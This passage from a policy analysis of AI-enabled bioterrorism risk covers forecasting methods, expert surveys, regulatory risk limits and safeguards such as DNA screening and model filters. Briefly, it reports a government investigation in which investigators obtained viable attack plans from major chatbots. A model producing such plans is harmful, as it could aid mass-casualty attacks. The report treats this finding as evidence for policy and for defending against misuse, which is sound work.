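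Most of the uncertainty about the yearly chance comes from the number of people able to carry out the work and the share of people who would try. Righetti's baseline range for the number of people able to carry out the work is 23,000 to 405,000, a factor of 18. His range for the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic is 10% to 40%, a factor of four. The final range for the yearly chance covers a factor of 70. If the inputs vary independently, the share of people who would try must account for most of the remaining uncertainty, which makes it uncertain by a factor of about 17.

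The share of people who would try is hard to estimate because it is so small. Righetti puts it below one in a million per year, even among the most highly trained people. An estimate that small can be ten times too high without looking absurd, whereas a 20% estimate can be at most five times too low. Uplift trials measure what people can do, so they don't help estimate how many would try.

This input also limits how far the risk rises. In the AI scenario, the number of capable people increases elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic increases only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less scientific training, and Righetti judges each of them less likely to try, even after doubling their rate of attempts in the AI scenario. If they were as likely to try as those who were already capable, the risk would also rise elevenfold.

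### Medians and means

Righetti's central baseline figures are a yearly chance of 0.15% and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Multiplying them gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the 2,000 he reports. The gap may not be a mistake, because the median of a product often differs from the product of the medians.

Suppose the number of attacks per century and the number of deaths per attack are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 20. The nine equally likely products are 1, 10, 10, 20, 20, 100, 200, 200 and 400, so the median number of deaths per century is 20. Multiplying the two medians, which are both 10, gives 100. The median of the products is lower because the low value is a tenth of the middle one, while the high value is only twice as large.

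Righetti's range for deaths per epidemic, from 100,000 to 10 million, is lopsided in the same way. It extends from 25 times below 2.5 million to four times above it. Another possible explanation is that 2.5 million is a mean. A log-normal curve with the same range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Taking 0.15% of the median gives 1,500, which is close to the reported figure.

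For decisions, the mean matters more than the median. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.2% or 3% a year, the median is 0.2%, but the chance of an event next year is the mean, 1.1%. Fitting log-normal curves to Righetti's ranges gives these rough means:

| | Baseline | AI meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, median | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Yearly chance, mean | 0.35% | 2.6% |
| Deaths per year, median | 2,000 | 14,000 |
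| Deaths per year, mean | 8,000 | 58,000 |

Righetti describes the difference between the two scenarios as 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. Using the means, the difference would be about 50,000 deaths a year. A government might wrongly reject a safeguard if it compared the cost with the smaller figure. But the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, where the estimates are least reliable, so an analyst should report both figures.

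### When the inputs are linked

A simulation that draws each input separately assumes that the inputs are independent. But if experts have underestimated how well AI helps with one stage of an attack, they have probably underestimated it for other stages too, because the same AI system would be helping with all of them.

An invented model with three inputs shows how much this matters. Each input has a 90% range from a third of its median to three times its median, and the three medians multiply to 1,000 deaths a year:

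| | Median deaths per year | 90% range | Mean deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs vary separately | 1,000 | 150–6,700 | 2,000 |
| Inputs rise and fall together | 1,000 | 37–27,000 | 7,400 |

Both rows have the same median, so reporting only the median would hide the difference between them. The links between real inputs probably fall between these extremes.

Differences between attackers create another kind of link. An analyst who multiplies average chances will therefore underestimate the risk, as with Mueller's twenty barriers.

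*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tool for such links called a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the events that affect it, with a separate probability for every combination of causes. An analyst can enter a new test result or incident at one point, and the software revises the probabilities elsewhere. But the number of probabilities grows quickly as causes are added. A stage that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32, and experts struggle to give even one reliably. After a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues reported that the field has no agreed best method and has not settled how to validate these models.

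Kempkey and colleagues give their estimate in words rather than numbers. They judge it "likely or probable" that more conflict between smaller powers would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and say the effect could be lower than they think or significantly higher. This avoids false precision, but the wording fits both a 5% rise and a tenfold one, so nobody can weigh the effect against the cost of a safeguard.

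### Asking experts for the total

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the final probability directly, and published their answers in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The question was how likely people are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or in an attack. The median expert answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

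This fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two aren't independent. Righetti used data from a forecasting survey to build his model, and the institute helped him run one. The conditions also differ, since passing a test is much easier than enabling thousands of people to do the work.

The experts' baseline of 0.3% a year is lower than the historical rate if research caused the 1977 influenza epidemic. One such epidemic in the past 80 years is a rate of 1.25% a year, about four times the experts' figure. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one in 80 years would be 21%, so the experts' figure is compatible with one epidemic but fits better with none.

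Some of the conditional answers are hard to reconcile. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task. That is slightly lower than the estimate for AI achieving a high test score, which would be a far smaller change in the world. Respondents may have treated the test score as a sign of rapid AI progress in general. More probably, people can't reliably distinguish between probabilities this small. If so, the survey shows that experts expect AI to raise the risk, but not whether the increase would be threefold or tenfold.

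### The tournament and the Delphi study

The institute had run a larger exercise from June to October 2022, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. According to Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the institute, most teams started from a base rate of about 0.3% a year for an epidemic of a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. That rate implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. Many teams then lowered their estimates because medicine has improved.

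The teams disagreed about whether the base rate for biological attacks should include attempts or only attacks that had killed enough people to meet the question's threshold. Most counted only attacks that met the threshold, which gave them a base rate of zero, so their forecasts depend almost entirely on judgement about technology and motives. Many doubted that anyone would choose a weapon so hard to make and aim when simpler ones are available.

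The experts on biological risk and the superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about particular causes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by terrorists or states. But when the institute asked about human extinction from disease by 2100, the experts' median estimate was 1%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. People who agree about the causes should not disagree that much about the total, so either one group's answers were inconsistent with each other or the experts had in mind a cause that the questions left out. Only seven of these experts answered the final survey, and the institute had recruited some of its experts through organizations concerned with existential risk, so they may have been more worried than others in their field.

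*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers from a Delphi study of 272 AI experts in late 2025. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. At a constant rate, 10% in five years is 2.1% a year, and 21.5% is 4.8% a year.

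These figures are not comparable with the epidemic forecasts, because an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. US agencies value preventing a death at about $13 million, so preventing a million deaths would be worth $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold. An expert who expected an expensive cyberattack but no deaths could therefore still give a high probability of catastrophe.

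The study also reports means, while the institute's survey reports medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 10%. The form of the question may have raised the answers too. Experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity, so someone who had no idea and treated all five as equally likely would put 20% on catastrophe.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. But the risks overlap, so the experts' estimates can't simply be combined and don't imply a total that high. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures describe what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They are more useful for ranking the risks, which was the study's purpose.

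### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published a survey, cited by Righetti, in which security experts saw a 50% chance of an attack with unconventional weapons within five years. Such an attack did happen if al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs count, but nothing in those five years resembled the catastrophe that people usually have in mind when they discuss these weapons.

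No attack killed at least 1,000 people in the five years the forecast covered. If only attacks on that scale count, this is weak evidence that the forecast was too high. The outcome had a 50% chance under the survey's figure and would have had a 95% chance under a forecast of 5%, so it favours the lower forecast by about two to one. The longer record is stronger evidence, because if the risk had been 50% every five years, the chance of no such attack in the twenty years to 2025 would have been only 6% (0.5⁴). The experts were probably too pessimistic about attacks on that scale, if that is what they meant.

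Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI, underestimating how fast it would improve. The median respondent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to match the top virologists on the laboratory test only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also passed another of the survey's tests, which used long written questions.

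Respondents who stood by their conditional answers should therefore have raised their forecast from 0.3% to about 1.5%. There is some evidence, though from a different panel, that forecasters did not. Parry and colleagues surveyed people after AI had passed the test, and their median forecast for a similar outcome in 2028 was 0.2%. By then, these people had also learned that AI had not helped novices finish the laboratory work in Massachusetts. Anyone could reasonably decide that the test meant less than they had assumed.

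Conditional forecasts are fragile because people who think an achievement is years away tend to imagine it arriving along with many others, and AI may reach it much sooner and without the others. Experts who misjudged when AI would reach it weren't necessarily wrong about epidemics, because predicting AI test scores requires different knowledge from predicting what terrorists will do.

### Nine predictions about an attack

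*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. In an interview edited by Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that an attack is major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The first major attack might therefore be a cyberattack that kills nobody.

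Casper expects that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction rules out only closed models with good safeguards. After an attack, many people would take the attack as proof that the safeguards were poor, so the prediction could hardly fail. A fairer test would have independent reviewers rate the safeguards of each leading model now, before anyone knows which one an attacker will use.

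The nine predictions concern how an attack would happen, so years without one would neither confirm nor refute them. When an attack happens, all nine will be judged on that one event. Nine correct predictions would be weaker evidence than nine independent successes, because the attacker's choice of method may settle several of them. Writing the predictions down beforehand is still valuable, because after an attack it is easy to believe that its causes had been obvious.

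### How long the record would take to decide

Suppose the Forecasting Research Institute's two figures are the only possible rates. Over ten years they give

at 0.3% a year: 1 − exp(−0.03) = 3%

at 1.5% a year: 1 − exp(−0.15) = 14%

A government might respond very differently to these two risks, but it probably won't be able to tell from ten years of experience which one it faces. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one favours the lower rate by only 1.13 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after such a decade, put the probability of the lower rate at 53%.

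For the record to favour the lower rate by ten to one, the quiet period *T* would have to satisfy

exp(0.012T) = 10

which gives about 190 years. The 0.012 is the difference between the two yearly rates. A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely in any year at the higher rate, and it would take about 134 quiet years to cancel it out. But the aim is to find out before that happens.

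Counting lesser events could show sooner which rate is true. Suppose that for every epidemic there are thirty serious attempts that fail or that the police stop, and that AI increases these attempts in the same proportion as epidemics. There would then be one such attempt every eleven years at the lower rate and about one every two years at the higher rate. On average, it would take about eleven years to gather ten-to-one evidence for the lower rate if it is true, and about six years for the higher rate if that is true. This speedup assumes that AI affects failed and successful attempts alike. If AI mainly helps attempts succeed, the number of failures could even fall as the danger rises. The number of recorded failures can also rise because the police are looking harder, so analysts need to record how far each plot got and how it was discovered.

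*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This is a good reason to improve those systems' safeguards, but a much weaker reason to change an estimate of the death rate, because lack of a plan may not be what stops most attackers.

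Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich that the group began using AI years ago. This is better evidence that real attackers want help from AI, but an analyst would also need to know whether the group now completes operations it used to abandon.

Trials can provide evidence even faster, because researchers choose how many people take part and don't have to wait for an attack. Within about a year, they can replace a guess about one input of a model, such as the share of people able to do the technical work. But they can't measure the share of people who would try, which is just as uncertain in Righetti's model, so research on failed plots and on what attackers want is at least as important as another trial.

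Forecasters could also test themselves on questions that resolve sooner. Williams suggests asking about the number of new virology graduates, AI's progress in biology, or the share of companies selling synthetic DNA that check their customers and orders. A poor record on such questions would be a reason to give a forecaster's estimate of 0.3% or 1.5% less weight, though a good record wouldn't prove that they can predict an epidemic.

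## Comparing the risk with a limit and choosing safeguards

To act on an estimate such as 0.3% a year, a government also has to decide how much risk is too much and which safeguards are worth their cost. Regulators of industrial plants and aircraft have faced both questions for decades, and some have set numerical limits on risk.

### The British limit for industrial accidents

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people against N. It is an exceedance curve that uses frequencies instead of shares. A regulator can draw a limit as a line on the same graph, and a plant breaks the limit if its curve rises above the line at any point.

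Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) fixed one point on such a line. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, extended that point into a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales:

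F(N) = 1 / (100 × N)

| Deaths | Highest tolerable frequency per site |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year |

A plant can meet the limit at 50 deaths but exceed it at higher death tolls. Suppose a plant has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing at least 50 people, which is half the limit. If the plant's risk curve has an exceedance exponent of 1.4, the curve falls faster than the limit line and stays below it. With an exponent of 0.7, the curve falls more slowly than the line and crosses it at about 500 deaths.

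The figure of one in 5,000 is a political judgement. HSE took it from studies of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam. The limit also applies to each site separately, so if 300 sites were all at the limit, the chance of such an accident somewhere in the country would be about 6% a year.

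An operator whose risk is below the limit still has to reduce it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's guidance valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that operators should spend up to ten times the benefit's value. A plant exactly on the limit line, whose worst accident would kill 1,000 people, has an expected toll of about 0.075 deaths a year (the sum of F(N) for every N from 1 to 1,000). Halving that would prevent about 1.1 deaths over 30 years, worth £1.9 million, so the operator might have to spend as much as £19 million. In practice, HSE's policy was not to enforce such spending when the only concern was how many people might die at once and no individual faced a high risk.

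### Aviation's limit

Aviation regulators limit how often each kind of system failure may happen on an aircraft. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by one aircraft. Regulators based this limit on accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and system failures had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one accident from system failures in ten million hours and divided that allowance among an assumed 100 kinds of failure.

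Test flights can't show that a new design meets this limit, because by the rule of three they would have to total three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, and the accuracy of the result depends on how well they know which failures are linked. The limit also applies only to failures that they class as catastrophic. It did not apply to an unintended activation of MCAS, because Boeing had put that in a lower category.

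### How AI rules define catastrophe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an AI model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with an unconventional weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

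California's law has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers. Both states once planned a higher threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 used 100 people, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the same number for New York's original law. The difference is large, since the Global Terrorism Database has almost four times as many attacks with more than 50 deaths as with more than 100.

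Neither law sets a probability, and "foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. Instead, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework with their own thresholds and follow it. In New York, they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable, but a company can set a threshold that is too lax and still comply fully.

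Both laws exclude information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, as long as the other source is not also an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one. The exclusion is close to the comparison in an uplift trial, where one group has only the internet.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, companies that follow the code must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself. They must leave a safety margin and hold back a model whose risks are not acceptable. The code describes the risk from unconventional weapons as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or significantly increasing the impact, but doesn't specify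 a number of deaths. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company chooses the level of risk it will accept, but has to set its tiers in advance so that it can't relax them just before a release.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its threshold for biology is the capability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. In its framework, xAI aims for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests on restricted subjects, a rate that doesn't measure the chance of a disaster.

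| | Size of harm | Probability | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year per site | – |
| US aviation rule | loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | – |
| California and New York | more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | none | developer sets its own |
| EU code | none for unconventional weapons | none | developer sets its own |
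| OpenAI (2025) | thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | none | help to novices |

### Could AI have a numerical limit?

Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds because capability is only the source of a risk, and a threshold based on it leaves out who would misuse the model and what else would stop them. Experts at a meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) also favoured numerical risk estimates where modelling is possible, partly because such estimates show whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe.

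Extending HSE's line to 100,000 deaths gives a limit of one such event in ten million years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that large at 0.3%, which is 30,000 times the limit. The median expert also thought that AI able to match top virologists on a laboratory test would add 1.2 percentage points, or 120,000 times the limit. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because HSE meant its limit for one factory and the survey covers the whole world. But if these opinions are even roughly right, people already live with a far greater risk from human-caused epidemics than Britain would tolerate from a chemical plant.

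Developers would also have to share any limit on the risk from AI. If the world accepted an extra 0.1% a year from AI, and ten developers each used the whole allowance, the total would be about 1%. Regulators also couldn't enforce the limit precisely while estimates such as Righetti's span a factor of 70. As a workable compromise, governments could choose the tolerable increase in risk, and analysts could work out which capabilities would exceed it. Companies would then test for those capabilities, as they do now, but would no longer choose the acceptable level of risk themselves.

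### Smaller stocks and greater distance

The reforms after Bhopal dealt mainly with information, planning and inspection. A 1986 American law made companies report their stocks of hazardous chemicals to local officials, who had to prepare emergency plans. In 1990 Congress required companies to assess their worst possible chemical releases and created an independent board to investigate accidents. European governments tightened their rules on major industrial hazards in 1987, and from 1996 they had to consider the distance between plants and homes. India passed a general environmental protection law in 1986 and rules on storing hazardous chemicals in 1989.

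It is hard to measure how much these laws helped. The US Environmental Protection Agency counted more than 1,500 accidents at plants covered by its programme in the ten years to 2013, with nearly 60 deaths in total. None killed thousands of people, as Bhopal did, but no accident at an American chemical plant had done so before the reforms either. The programme also did not cover ammonium nitrate, which exploded at a fertilizer store in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people.

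The effect of a smaller stock is more certain, because a plant can't release material it doesn't have. Yet the former Union Carbide plant in West Virginia went on storing the chemical that leaked at Bhopal for decades. Its later owner, Bayer, promised to cut the stock by 80% only after an explosion elsewhere in the plant killed two workers in 2008, and stopped using the chemical in 2011. Smaller stocks can mean more deliveries, which move part of the danger onto roads and railways. The risk falls most when a company makes the chemical where it uses it, or replaces it with a safer one.

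Keeping people at a distance reduces the harm an accident would do without changing the plant itself. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* notes that identical plants in different surroundings have the same hazard range but different consequences. HSE advises against most new housing where a resident's risk of death from the plant would exceed ten in a million a year, and doesn't object below one in a million. Between those figures, it considers factors such as the number of residents and how vulnerable they are. Refusing permission for new homes is much cheaper than moving people out of existing ones, so this safeguard is most valuable before homes are built near the plant.

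### Screening DNA orders

Some companies that make DNA for laboratories screen orders by checking the customer and comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. Like guards on nuclear material, screening works whichever AI model a customer has used. Many of the largest companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government told scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for new rules to replace that policy. Voluntary screening protects less than a legal requirement would, because companies can save money by not screening.

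The best available estimate of how much safeguards would reduce the risk comes from expert opinion. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.3% as a baseline, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The second figure fell to 0.4% if governments also required screening of DNA orders and AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase. Few of these experts can have had data on how often screening stops anyone. Records of how many orders companies refuse, and why, would be a better basis for the next estimate.

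### Safeguards on AI models

In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote with about 100 other experts, reports this and adds that it is still hard to tell how much physical obstacles hold novices back. The tests left open whether the models would provide such help, and the developers treated that uncertainty as a reason for caution.

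Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters that block detailed help with unconventional weapons. OpenAI did something similar for biology with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies said they lacked firm evidence that the models had crossed the threshold. The filters are meant to allow ordinary scientific questions. They matter more now that Anthropic can no longer rule out that its models would help skilled users. California now requires developers to publish any general restrictions on the use of each new frontier model.

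The EU code gives other examples of safeguards, such as removing harmful material from the training data and giving vetted users access to a model first. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be. These percentages measure how many experts expect a safeguard to help, but not how much it would reduce the risk.

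### Open-weight models and the cost to research

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. But open weights let researchers study the model closely, let hospitals keep patient data on their own computers, and make users less dependent on a few companies.

If open-weight models catch up with the leading closed ones, safeguards on the closed ones mainly delay the added risk. Suppose a new capability adds 1 percentage point a year to the risk of a disaster, and a filter on closed models halves that. Over ten years, a lasting filter would reduce the total by 5 points. If an equally capable open-weight model without the filter appears after one year, the reduction is only half a point. That year is still useful if governments use it to introduce measures that don't depend on the model, such as screening.

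Developers can also make open-weight models safer before release. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, found that removing dangerous biology from the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of the subject, with little loss of other abilities. Before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold. One sensible test is how much risk a release adds beyond that of models people can already download, though many small increases can add up to a large one.

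Filters also block some legitimate research. Suppose biologists ask 100 million questions a year, a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, and each mistake wastes 15 minutes. That comes to 125,000 hours, or $10 million at $80 an hour. US agencies value preventing one death at more than that, so the filter would be worth having if it prevented one expected death a year. The calculation would change if the filter delayed a vaccine, because a few mistakes of that kind could do more harm than the other half a million. Giving vetted scientists wider access reduces these losses, provided that small laboratories and those in poorer countries can get through the vetting.

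### Detection and emergency response

Detection and emergency response limit the harm after prevention has failed. Some of the clearest evidence of their value comes from Bangladesh, where a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970. The country later built shelters and a warning system that relies on tens of thousands of volunteers, and a cyclone of comparable strength in 2007 killed about 3,400. Other things had changed too, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a large drop. Chemical leaks leave much less time to warn people, although even at Bhopal simple advice could have saved lives.

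On an F-N graph, prevention moves the curve down and emergency response moves it to the left. Halving the frequency of events halves the expected toll, and so does halving the deaths in each event, but the two have different effects on the chance of a very large event. Halving the frequency makes events above any given size 2 times rarer. Halving the deaths makes them 2.6 times rarer if the exceedance exponent is 1.4 (2^1.4), but only 1.5 times rarer if the exponent is 0.55, so in that case preventing half of the events would do more.

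### When safeguards overlap

Two safeguards that each halve a risk don't necessarily quarter it. In this invented example, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. Each safeguard costs $400 million a year and stops half of the attacks when used alone. The first one therefore saves 50 lives a year at $8 million each. The value of adding the second depends on which attacks it stops:

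| The second safeguard stops | Yearly risk with both | Extra lives saved per year | Cost per extra life |
|---|---|---|---|
| only attacks the first would stop anyway | 0.5% | 0 | no lives saved |
| half of those that get past the first | 0.25% | 25 | $16 million |
| all of those that get past the first | 0 | 50 | $8 million |

If preventing a death is worth $13 million, the second safeguard would have to save at least 31 extra lives a year to justify its cost. It does so only in the last row.

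The case in the top row can easily happen. If half of the attackers are amateurs whom either safeguard would stop, and the other half are experts whom neither would, then either safeguard alone halves the risk and adding the other doesn't reduce it further. Two filters trained on the same examples are likely to stop mostly the same attackers. An AI filter and a check on DNA orders probably overlap less, because one acts on advice and the other on materials, but a skilled scientist with a legitimate laboratory might have little trouble with either.

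The Forecasting Research Institute's published figures don't show how much the effects of these two kinds of measure overlap. If the measures were equally effective and independent, either one alone would cut the risk by 43%, from 1.25% to 0.7%, and both together would cut it to 0.4%. The combined result would also be 0.4% if one measure produced the whole reduction and the other had no effect. A government that can afford only one needs the experts' estimate for each measure alone as well as for both together.
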